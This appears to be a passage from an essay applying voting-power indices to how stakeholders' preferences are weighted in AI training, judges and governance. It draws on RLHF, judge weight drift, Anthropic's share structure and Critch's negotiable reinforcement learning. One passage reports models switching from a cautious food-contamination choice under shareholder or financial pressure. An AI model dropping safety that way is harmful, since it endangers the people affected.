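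Under the first rules, the strong member has a veto. Its average share of the points over all rounds almost exactly matches the Shapley–Shubik prediction, but this is partly a coincidence, because the way groups split the points changed between rounds. About a third of groups split them equally in the first round and hardly any did in the last, as players learned to leave somebody out. By the end, strong members were getting more than either index predicts.

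Adding a member with one vote to either of the first two bodies produces the third. Adding one to the first body removes the veto, and the members with two votes rose from 19.7 points to 27.3. When one was added to the second body, the strong member rose from 46.2 points to 59.7. Both gains are examples of the paradox of new members, and the indices had predicted them.

The new member got 5.6 points on average and less than one in the last four rounds, although both indices give it 10. It could win only with both two-vote members, and such coalitions formed in 8 of 160 games. The bargaining model gives the strong member 45 points, which is further from the observed average than the indices' values are. However, the students bargained freely, while the model chooses a proposer at random.

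In this experiment the indices predicted who would gain from a change of rules better than they predicted how much anyone would get. *Gaining power through enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2010) shows that the paradox can also arise in a Baron–Ferejohn bargaining model, so observing it doesn't favour the indices over that model. Because the players were dividing a prize, the games test P-power and can't show how well the Banzhaf index measures influence over a yes-or-no decision.

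In *Power and preferences*, Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) report a second experiment, run in Moscow. They confirmed the basic findings with new data and also studied players who had preferences about whom to join. Even small changes in those preferences produced statistically significant changes in players' shares. This supports Garrett and Tsebelis's objection, at least for predicting who gets what.

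### Money follows seats

The court rulings that equalised American state legislative districts in the 1960s came close to a natural experiment. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2002) compares the money that states sent to local governments before and after the rulings. Counties with more seats per person had received more money per person, and counties that lost seats went on to receive a smaller share. The paper estimates that equalising the districts moved about $7 billion a year from formerly over-represented counties to formerly under-represented ones.

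An earlier version of the study (2000) describes the data, which cover about 3,100 counties. In 1960 the average county had 65 percent more seats per person than its state as a whole, because most counties were small and rural. To smooth out yearly changes, the researchers compared average transfers for 1957 and 1962 with those for 1977 and 1982. The variance of counties' transfers per person, relative to their state's average, fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

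Following the same counties over time gives stronger evidence than comparing different counties at one date, since a county's lasting needs, such as long rural roads, affect both periods. But average transfers per person, adjusted for inflation, nearly doubled between 1962 and 1977, and new programmes may have favoured cities and suburbs for reasons unrelated to the reform.

Earlier studies had found little effect because most looked at each state's total spending. The under-represented areas included both Democratic cities and Republican suburbs, so equal districts barely changed the balance between the parties or the size of budgets. Malapportionment can therefore redirect a great deal of money even where measured partisan bias is close to zero.

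De Mouzon and colleagues cite similar findings from Germany, where districts with more representatives receive more government funds, and from the EU, where countries' representation in the Council helps explain how the EU divides its budget. The American evidence concerns seats per person. It can't show which power index is better, because weight and power nearly coincide in a large legislature.

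Seat allocation explains only part of the differences in spending. *The Last Shall Be Last*, a study of six American states, confirms that malapportionment affects spending in individual districts, but it also finds that districts with more immigrants received significantly less money, after controlling for many other factors.

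## Experiments on stakeholders' influence over AI models

Unlike county supervisors, the people whose preferences shape an AI model usually have no stated number of votes, but the way a developer collects and combines their preferences still gives each of them a share of influence over the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers choose raters and combine their judgments in very different ways, often without giving reasons.

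For AI models, the counterpart of voting power is effective influence, or how much a model's behaviour changes when one stakeholder's preferences or weight change. Researchers can study it experimentally by changing the ratings, the wording of a request or the training and observing how the model behaves.

### Chosen weights and accidental ones

A developer can serve several people at once by adding up their satisfaction with explicit weights:

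$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(y)$$

Here $u_i(y)$ is stakeholder $i$'s satisfaction with answer $y$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Training then makes answers with a high $R$ more likely. The weights are shares, so anyone can compare them with a benchmark. But they aren't the same as effective influence, since a stakeholder who likes every answer equally never affects the ranking, whatever her weight.

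Choosing weights raises the same questions here as in a parliament. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) combines groups' predicted opinions in three ways: in proportion to population, equally, or with extra weight for small groups. For groups with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the population, the third method gives weights of 20, 35 and 45 percent. *APPA* (2026) instead adjusts the weights during training, raising them for groups that the model serves badly and returning to a plain average once all groups do about equally well.

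Many developers set no weights and pool ratings instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The fitting adds up errors over comparisons rather than people, so someone who rates three times as many pairs counts three times as much.

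Suppose 60 percent of raters are occasional raters who prefer answer X, and 40 percent are frequent raters who prefer Y and each rate three times as many pairs. The frequent raters supply two-thirds of the comparisons, so Y's score is higher by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the standard setup, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its earlier probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high scores. If X and Y were equally likely before training, the results are:

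| | Y's supporters rate three times as often | Everybody rates equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Y's share of people | 40% | 40% |
| Y's share of comparisons | 67% | 40% |
| Y's share of answers, $\beta = 1$ | 67% | 40% |
| Y's share of answers, $\beta = 5$ | 97% | 12% |

The 97 percent and 12 percent figures both come from a count of ratings and a training setting that the developer probably picked for other reasons, so nobody chose either figure.

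Random sampling can fix the first problem. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that pooled labels estimate a population's preferences without bias if each label comes from a person drawn at random from that population. With 100 labels and a true share of 40 percent, the typical error is about 5 points. Differences in how many comparisons each rater labels don't always matter. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged one of its measures by comparison and separately by rater, the results differed by less than a point in every category.

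Even with equal counts, the fitting rule still affects the result. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule whose result depends on which alternatives are available.

Suppose everybody rates equally often, and the developer adds Z, a slightly worse rewording of Y. The 60 percent rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X still beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. Y beats X only 40 percent of the time but beats Z every time, which averages 70 percent. Y now gets the highest score, even though no rater has changed her mind and most still prefer X to Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though somebody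 has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

Some developers also replace the ratings for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. A group with 40 percent of the ratings then has no influence if all the other raters agree with each other on every pair, just as a member with 40 votes has no influence when the only other member has 60 and a proposal needs 51. If the other raters are split, the group can still decide which answer gets the majority.

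Several experiments confirm that a single pooled score serves minorities badly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds this with controlled preference data. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses sixty simulated raters with known biases, each making about four hundred judgments. A bias parameter shared by all raters predicted the choices of those who leaned against the average no better than chance. A separate parameter for each rater worked about as well as possible, so the ratings did contain information about the minority that pooling discarded.

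*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' scores with the survey answers of American demographic groups. Some models match a given group more closely than others do, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, is much the same for every model. Switching to another reward model is therefore unlikely to help a badly matched group much.

### A judge that resets the weights

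Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to judge open-ended tasks. A judge that gives one overall score must estimate how satisfied each person would be and decide how much each person counts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps for group travel plans.

They took five real travel requests, adapted each to 2, 3, 5 and 8 travellers, and prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan for every version, which made 60 plans. They then reworded each plan 55 times, changing the order, phrasing or layout but keeping the itinerary and how well it met each traveller's needs. Three judge models scored all of them from 1 to 10, and also scored each original plan five times.

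For good and middling plans, the variance in scores across rewordings rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. With eight travellers, it was 2.6 times the variance from scoring the same text repeatedly. In one plan for three people, changing only the order in which the text discussed them raised a judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

To find out how much of this came from the weights, Zheng and colleagues asked one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, to state a weight $w_i$ and a satisfaction score $\hat u_i$ for each traveller. They compared each weight with its average $\bar w_i$ across rewordings of the same plan and calculated the resulting change in the total score:

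$$\Delta R_w = \sum_i (w_i - \bar w_i)\,\hat u_i$$

One plan for five travellers shows how this works:

| Traveller | Average weight | Weight this time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.100 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.100 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.300 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 0.300 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.255 | 0.200 | 6 |

The judge happened to give more weight to the two unhappy travellers, which lowered the plan's score from about 4.4 to 3.7. Had all five been equally satisfied, the same change in weights would have made no difference. For two travellers, the shift is simply the change in one traveller's weight times the difference in their satisfaction. In general, if every weight is equally unstable, the variance that the weights add to the score is

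$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where $n$ is the number of travellers, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of each weight, and $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is the variance of satisfaction across travellers.

Across all the good and middling plans the weights moved only a little, but the effect grew with the size of the group. The last two columns give the shift in the score as a percentage of its standard deviation across rewordings:

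| Travellers | Standard deviation of a weight, relative to its average | Average shift | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 10.7% | 37.7% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 14.4% | 37.9% |

Such shifts matter because they can reverse what training encourages. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to a request, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one plan gives two travellers satisfaction scores of 9 and 3, and another gives both 6. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the uneven plan scores 6.3 overall, so training favours it over the even plan, which scores 6. If the weights are swapped, the uneven plan scores 5.7 and training favours the even one.

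Zheng and colleagues also calculate how often judge error of any kind reverses the direction of training. If the error has the same variance as the real differences in quality and the model writes eight answers, an answer one standard deviation better than average gets a below-average score about 14 percent of the time.

Unstable weights probably cause only a small part of these reversals. They explained 2 to 7 percent of the variance in scores, and most of the rest came from other errors, such as unstable estimates of satisfaction. The percentages in the table are relative to the spread among rewordings of one plan, so they don't show how often weights alone would reverse the order of two different plans. The risk of a reversal is greatest when the plans' scores are close and the travellers' interests conflict.

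The proposed remedy, DECOMPR, fixes the weights once per request, before the judge sees any plan. Travellers whose needs are harder to meet get more weight. In one illustration, a traveller with four firm requirements gets 67 percent and one with none gets 9 percent. Between two and eight travellers, the variance across rewordings grew by a factor of 1.18 with fixed weights of this kind, 1.20 with equal weights, and 1.58 when the judge set the weights. Stable weights aren't necessarily fair, however, and a traveller could get more weight by listing more demands.

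DECOMPR also did best as a training reward. On 650 new tasks, the resulting model scored 7.07 for the group's satisfaction, compared with 6.50 for a model trained with an overall judge score and 6.17 before this training. Its fairness score was 49.8, compared with 46.4 and 48.1, respectively. But DECOMPR also changes how the judge estimates satisfaction, by assessing each traveller separately and checking facts with tools, so the improvement can't be attributed to fixed weights alone.

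The fluctuations that Zheng and colleagues call "weight drift" are noise around the judge's average weights. At the IMF, votes stay fixed while members' economies change, whereas here the weights vary while the travellers and their request stay the same. Averaging many scores would remove the noise, but it would not correct a judge that consistently gave one traveller twice her agreed share. Noise can also look like drift. In the five-traveller example, the half-sum index between the weights used and the average weights is 12 points, although nothing about the travellers has changed. Anyone monitoring an AI system's weights would have to average out such noise before looking for a trend.

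### Five stakeholders before and after training

A model can also favour some groups without anyone asking it to weigh them. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base version has learned only to predict text, while the instruct version was trained further to follow instructions and behave as its developer intends.

Park wrote eight business scenarios, such as cutting costs or moving a facility, each with a legitimate request from five stakeholders: shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. Each version ranked the five stakeholders by priority 50 times per scenario, for 400 rankings per version. Park turned each ranking into weights by giving the top stakeholder 5 points, the next 4 and so on down to 1, then dividing each score by 15.

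| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average weight | 0.279 | 0.199 |
| Customers' average weight | 0.208 | 0.275 |
| Sum of absolute differences from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |
| Half-sum index against equal weights | 0.158 | 0.150 |

Across the scenarios, shareholders consistently lost priority, while customers and employees gained it. Shareholders alone lost 8 points of weight, so at least that much moved between stakeholders, but the half-sum index against equal weights fell by less than a point. As with the US Senate, a summary index can barely change while individual shares change a great deal.

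An index of 0.15 is also larger than it looks, because even a model that gave the same ranking every time would reach only 0.20. The scoring limits the index by giving the top stakeholder in a ranking at most a third of the weight and the bottom one at least a fifteenth.

Comparing two versions of one model provides good evidence that the further training caused the change. The comparison can't separate the effect of learning to follow instructions from the effect of learning particular values. The base version also sometimes gave unusable answers, which Park discarded and replaced. The experiment measures how much priority a model gives to shareholders in invented cases, not how much influence actual shareholders had on its training. Equal weighting is only one possible benchmark, and a company might have good reasons to reject it.

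Park tested only neutral prompts in this experiment, so it is less clear whether a company could correct such priorities through its instructions. A companion experiment gave models two options, such as halting food production or continuing while contamination rose but stayed within legal limits. In cases where a model at first favoured the more cautious or ethical option, Park added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. The base version's majority choice switched in 67 percent of these tests and the instruct version's in 9 percent. Among commercial models, GPT-5 mini's switched in 25 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 2 percent. Many people would want a model to resist that kind of pressure, but the same resistance could make it hard for a company to change a model's priorities when it has good reason to.

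### Answers in proportion to population

RLHF can give a narrow majority complete control over a model's answers. If 50.1 percent of people prefer one answer and 49.9 percent prefer another, training that only maximises the reward produces the first answer every time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead aim for a model that gives each answer about as often as people rank it first.

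Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this exactly. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the raters' favourite in the second, so no method that uses only the pooled comparisons can match both.

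Kim and colleagues therefore estimate an upper limit. Everybody whose favourite is answer $i$ prefers it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the answer's worst result, $u_i$. The method gives each answer the probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

With two answers this is exactly proportional. In both populations above, it gives each of the three answers a third.

They divide each answer's probability by the share of people who rank it first, and measure success by the lowest of these ratios. A value of 1 means an exact match. This measure is the reciprocal of a one-sided maximal ratio and has the same weakness of reflecting only the worst-served group.

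In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF scored 0 on this measure and the proportional method scored 0.49, meaning that under it every group's favourite got at least about half its proportional share. However, people preferred RLHF's choice to a randomly drawn film 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the proportional method. A setting in the proportional method lets the developer choose a balance between proportionality and popularity. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because no rule can guarantee every group a proportional share and also always pick an answer that beats each of the others by majority.

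The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues used the proportional method to train a small model on simulated people's favourite colours. It scored 0.09, which means that at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 0. On a larger set of general requests, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the raters, the proportional method scored 0.50 for groups that differed in preferred style and 0.14 for groups that differed in expertise, compared with 0.38 and 0.13 for direct preference optimisation.

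A proportional target makes sense for film recommendations or contested opinions, but a patient asking about a drug dose shouldn't get each answer as often as people believe it. The target also reflects only people's first choices, so it gives no weight to a compromise that everybody ranks second.

Choosing a proportional target doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that the standard form of GRPO pushes a model towards the majority's answer even when the reward is for matching a whole distribution of opinion. Training rewards each answer for scoring higher than the others in its group. Generating more answers per request doesn't remove the bias, but the paper gives a corrected calculation that removes it.

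Another approach changes who does the rating. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, selecting a representative panel by lottery, to decide whose ratings count. It compares models trained this way with models trained on ratings from everyone in PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics, and from a subset of those raters representative of the United States. Changing the raters can also change how much a model learns in the same number of training steps, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in behaviour to representation alone.

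*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares a group's share of the training data with its apparent influence on the model. It varies the share $p$ that comes from one of two groups, then counts the questions on which the model gives that group's majority answer ($n_1$) and the other group's ($n_2$). The agreement score is $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$, and when $p$ is above one half, the amplification score is the agreement score minus $p$. If a group supplies 70 percent of the data and the model gives its majority answer on 54 questions and the other group's on 6, agreement is 0.90 and amplification is 0.20, which means the group's apparent influence is 20 percentage points above its share of the data.

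None of these studies took shares that real principals (the people or organisations a system is supposed to serve) had agreed among themselves and tracked them over years. The researchers chose the weights, inferred them from ratings or a model's answers, or took equality or population as the target. They compared rewordings, training methods or versions of a model, while the stakeholders stayed the same. The experiments therefore show that an AI model's implicit shares can be unstable or far from a benchmark, but there is still no measurement of drift in an AI system to compare with the IMF's.

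## A procedure for tracking drift in an AI objective

A developer could combine power indices, dated benchmarks and the half-sum index into a running record of drift in an AI system's objective. No developer has published such a record, and parts of this proposal may be impractical.

Stakeholders can hold shares at two levels. If three organisations own an AI system together, each may have votes in the body that decides what the system should pursue, and the objective they adopt may also give a weight to each organisation's satisfaction. These votes and weights can differ completely. A charity's trustees, for example, have all the votes on how to spend its money but must spend it on other people.

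### Votes in the body that sets the objective

Power indices apply directly to shareholder votes, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides in an unusual way. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. It belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. Holders of Class A stock, which the public can buy, split the other 49.9 percent. Under majority rule, the Class F share therefore has a power index of 1 and every other holding has 0. The arrangement comes from a filing of October 2026, and Anthropic completed its public offering on November 19, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

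The founders' 50.1 percent of the vote is fixed, because issuing new stock doesn't dilute it, but their share of ownership can change. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg mentions a block of 846.8 million shares that makes up about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2 percent of the company. The gap between the Class F share's voting weight and the founders' ownership would then grow from about 40 percentage points to 48 without any change in the rules.

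If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven founders who all vote yes or no always produce a majority. If one left and the other six voted by coin toss, they would split three against three in 20 of 64 cases, and the Class A holders would then decide. One departure could raise the Class A holders' power from zero to almost a third, while the official division of votes stayed at 50.1 and 49.9 percent. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

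Voting rules also differ by decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, a separate share that elects a majority of the board but has no vote on general shareholder matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two shares' powers as if they were percentages of the same vote. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. An analyst would need a separate index for each kind of decision, as at the IMF.

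None of these indices is a weight in the objective that Anthropic trains Claude to pursue. The board supervises the executives, who, with their staff, decide how to train the model. The founders' power over shareholder votes doesn't mean that the objective counts only the founders' satisfaction.

### When a weighted sum works like a vote

Getting from the weights in an objective to a measure of power takes another step. Take a system that must either make some change or leave things as they are. Write $d_i$ for how much party $i$ would gain from the change, with a negative number for a loss. The system makes the change if

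$$\sum_i w_i d_i > 0$$

When all preferences are equally strong, each $d_i$ is either 1 or −1, and the decision is a weighted vote in which the change goes ahead only if its supporters have more weight than its opponents. If the weights are 50, 30 and 20 and a tie leaves things as they are, this is the body $[51;\ 50, 30, 20]$ again, so the parties' normalised Banzhaf indices are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

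If C's preferences become three times as strong, its weight of 20 counts as 60. The total is then 140, and a change needs more than 70. Any two parties can reach that together, but none can alone, so each has a third of the power even though nobody has changed the weights.

The change in strength can be much smaller than that:

| Strength of C's preferences, relative to the others' | A's power | B's power | C's power |
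|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At 0.99, A outweighs B and C together and decides everything. At 1.01, B and C together narrowly outweigh A.

These jumps depend on each party caring equally about every decision, which is rarely true. If the gains $d_i$ are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, removing party $i$'s input changes the decision with probability

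$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}$$

With equal standard deviations, removing A changes 30 percent of decisions, removing B 16 percent and removing C 11 percent. Tripling the strength of C's preferences changes these figures to 20, 12 and 25 percent. C's share of their sum rises gradually from 19 to 44 percent.

In this formula, a party's weight appears only multiplied by the scale of its utilities, so tripling either one has the same effect. An agreement on weights therefore does little to set each party's influence unless it also fixes the scales.

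The problem already arises in training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines several reward signals for a medical model, some 0-or-1 checks and others continuous scores. If the developer just adds the signals up, those with larger numerical ranges dominate. The paper rescales each signal using a mean and standard deviation estimated once, because recalculating them during early training makes the target unstable. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO with several rewards can optimise one at the expense of the others, and rescales them by their variance so that all contribute evenly. Parties who had agreed on unequal weights could rescale the rewards first and then apply the weights.

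But rescaling can erase a real change, such as C coming to care three times as much as before. There is no agreed way to compare how strongly different parties feel, so the parties have to decide whether such changes should count. Whatever they decide, the developer should record each scale, when it was set and which cases were used, and should treat a new scale as a change in the weights.

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) has the same problem with tests that compare AI models. It gives each stakeholder group an importance weight, and Waggoner argues that a group can dominate only if this weight gives it more authority. But under one of the framework's axioms, multiplying a group's utilities by $\lambda$ multiplies its influence on each part of the test by $\lambda^\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, a group with utilities three times as large has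 three times the effect on the total. The developer can prevent this by setting $\alpha$ to 0 or by first making each group's influence add up to the same amount. Waggoner also limits how far weights can move when utilities change slightly, but this doesn't necessarily keep power stable, since a 1 percent change in C's scale can raise its power from a fifth to a third.

### The steps

The procedure has five steps:

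1. Record each party's weight, the scale of its utilities and the date of the agreement. If the developer pools ratings without setting weights, record each group's share of the comparisons instead.
2. Choose one or more benchmarks, with a date and a source for each.
3. Estimate each party's effective influence by changing or removing its input.
4. Report separately the gaps between weight and influence, weight and benchmark, and influence and benchmark.
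5. Decide in advance how large a gap triggers a review.

The third step is the hardest. A version that needs little compute scores the same set of answers with and without one party's input and counts how often the preferred answer changes. This measures the party's influence on the objective but not on the model's behaviour. Halpern and colleagues explain that training can turn a small difference in scores into a much larger difference in behaviour. Measuring behaviour means retraining the model without that party's input, which takes a lot of compute.

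The developer has to use the same method at each review. If parties are equally likely to be for or against a change, independently of each other, reversing one party's preference alters the decision twice as often as removing it. In the running example, reversing A's preference changes the result in three-quarters of cases and removing it in three-eighths. Switching methods between reviews would therefore halve or double everyone's measured influence. The set of test decisions should also stay the same, and the parties should disagree about a fair number of them. If they agreed on everything, removing any one of them would change nothing, even though all were getting what they wanted.

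Removing one party at a time can also hide influence. If B and C want the same answer and either one's input is enough to produce it, removing only one of them has no effect. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using power indices to explain AI systems, compares this leave-one-out method with the Shapley and Banzhaf values, which extend the two main voting indices to any numerical outcome, such as the percentage of requests that a model refuses. These values average a party's effect over many combinations of the others, so B and C would each get some credit. With five parties, leave-one-out takes six training runs and the full average takes 32, including one without any party's input. That run is worth doing even with leave-one-out, because it shows the tendencies from the model's earlier training that no current party chose.

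Treating several parties as one group reduces the number of runs, but Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings aren't comparable. In the running example, B and C have 0.4 of the power between them when they vote separately. As a single bloc with 50 votes they would have 0.5, because neither side could then pass anything without the other. An analyst who merged them between two reviews could mistake the difference for drift.

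The fourth step keeps the gaps apart because they can move in different directions. These are the half-sum indices for the running example, using the calculated power indices as the estimate of influence and 35, 30 and 35 percent as the current benchmark:

| | Weight and power | Weight and benchmark | Power and benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong preferences | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C's preferences three times as strong | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

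In the first row, the first two gaps happen to add up to the third. In the second row, the gap between power and benchmark is almost zero, although the weights are as out of date as before. An analyst who published only the last column would report a large improvement that nobody had agreed to and that a change in C's scale could reverse.

The gaps also call for different remedies. If weights are far from the benchmark, the parties may want to renegotiate them. If weights match the benchmark but influence doesn't, the cause is more likely the scales or the training method, which the developer may be able to fix without reopening the agreement.

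The trigger has to allow for noise. The half-sum index can't be negative, so random errors push it above zero even when there is no true gap. If each of three estimated shares has a standard error of 2 points, the index will then average about 2.4 points. Measuring the same model several times would show how large this effect is. A judge model that resets the weights each time, like those studied by Zheng and colleagues, would add more noise.

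The parties might start a review when the half-sum index between weight and benchmark passes 10 points, as it does in the running example. To protect very small parties, they could add a second trigger for a maximal ratio above 1.5 (C's is 1.75) and a third for any party whose influence falls to zero. The parties can negotiate these thresholds, but they should fix them before anyone knows who will benefit.

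A trigger should start a review rather than change the weights automatically, because the gap may be deliberate or the benchmark may be faulty. But if the parties with too much weight can block every proposal, the review may achieve nothing. The agreement could therefore include a default, such as closing a third of the gap, that takes effect unless the parties agree on something else.

### Changes the parties agreed to in advance

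Sometimes the weights should change under the original deal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) models two parties who build a machine to act for both of them but have different beliefs about what it will observe. They look for a Pareto optimal policy, one where no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

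Critch proves that such a policy must do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and it must shift weight towards whichever party's beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If party $j$ starts with weight $w_{j,0}$, its weight after the observations $o_1, \ldots, o_t$ is

$$w_{j,t} = \frac{w_{j,0}\,P_j(o_1,\ldots,o_t)}{\sum_k w_{k,0}\,P_k(o_1,\ldots,o_t)}$$

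where $P_j$ is the probability that party $j$'s beliefs gave to those observations, given the machine's actions.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each of them expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. If it always splits the cake, each gets only 20.

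With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, compared with 20 for splitting it. Fixed weights can't produce this policy. If Alice's fixed weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range, the same person gets the whole cake every time. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two choices tie, but one person still expects no more than 20.

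In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet, and the robot settles it. If they had the same beliefs, they would have nothing to bet on, and the weights would stay fixed. The rule gives no extra weight to a party for becoming richer or more populous, so it doesn't justify following a benchmark such as economic size.

The result extends to more than two parties, and it affects what counts as drift. Suppose that in the running example A and B gave some event a 50 percent chance, C gave it 80 percent, and it happened. Under Critch's rule, weights of 50, 30 and 20 become 44.6, 26.8 and 28.6. An analyst who compared these with the original weights would find a gap of 8.6 points, all of it produced by a rule the parties had agreed to in advance. In the first step, the analyst should therefore also record any rule for updating the weights. The analyst can then compare the actual weights with those the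 rule gives.

Small differences in foresight add up. If two parties start with equal weights, and one gives a 60 percent chance and the other 50 percent to each of ten events that all happen, the better forecaster ends up with 86 percent of the weight. Each party may have favored this arrangement beforehand because it expected to be the better forecaster. Parties who wanted a guaranteed minimum would probably have to give up some of the expected benefit.

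Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, since she should then reconsider her view before betting. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, because a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too.

### Gaming and disputed benchmarks

Once a measurement determines influence, the parties have a reason to manipulate the measurement. They could recruit extra raters, exaggerate their preferences or move resources into whatever the benchmark counts, as governments can at the World Bank. Critch notes that parties may also misreport their beliefs or overstate how well they would do without an agreement.

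Fixing the scales prevents the simplest exaggeration, but a party can still gain influence by misreporting which decisions it cares about. Suppose the developer rescales each party's preferences to have the same variance over 100 decisions. A and B care equally about all of them, while C reports caring about only ten. C's preferences on those ten then count about 3.2 times as strongly, its weight of 20 works like 63, and it has as much power there as A or B. This is reasonable if C really is indifferent to the other 90, since it has given up its influence over them. But C could claim indifference wherever it expects A and B to choose what it wants anyway, and save its influence for the rest. The developer could make this harder by drawing the test decisions at random after the parties have reported their preferences. Benchmarks from census counts or other public statistics are also harder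 to manipulate than the parties' own reports.

Organisations that share an AI system could disagree about what to measure as much as IMF members do. Some might want to count users, others money, computing power or the ability to build a rival system. Some of these figures are secret, and some change quickly.

The procedure can narrow that argument without settling it. In the running example, A has too much weight and C too little, whether the benchmark is current population or equal shares. Only B's position depends on the choice, and it differs by just over 3 points. The parties could start with the adjustments that every proposed benchmark supports.

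### Threats and settled bargains

A more serious problem with a benchmark based on bargaining strength is that it could reward a party for becoming more dangerous. Bargaining theory usually starts from what each party would get if the talks failed. If two parties are dividing 100 points and each would get 20 without a deal, splitting the gains from agreement equally gives each of them 50.

| | First party without a deal | Second party without a deal | Division with a deal |
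|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 50 and 50 |
| The first party improves its own prospects | 40 | 20 | 60 and 40 |
| The first party threatens to ruin the other's prospects | 20 | 0 | 60 and 40 |

The first party gains equally from doing something useful and from making a threat. A benchmark that tracked only the resulting division couldn't tell the two apart. The parties could instead base the benchmark on what each could achieve on its own if the others didn't interfere, which would count the 40 but ignore the threat. This distinction is hard to make in practice, since the same computing centre could support a useful rival system or an attack.

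Ignoring bargaining strength altogether could also drive powerful parties away, since a party that receives much less than it could get alone has little reason to stay, even if everyone else thinks the shares are fair. Critch argues that parties who don't find shared ownership attractive enough will build separate systems, and that between states this could lead to an arms race with less time for safety.

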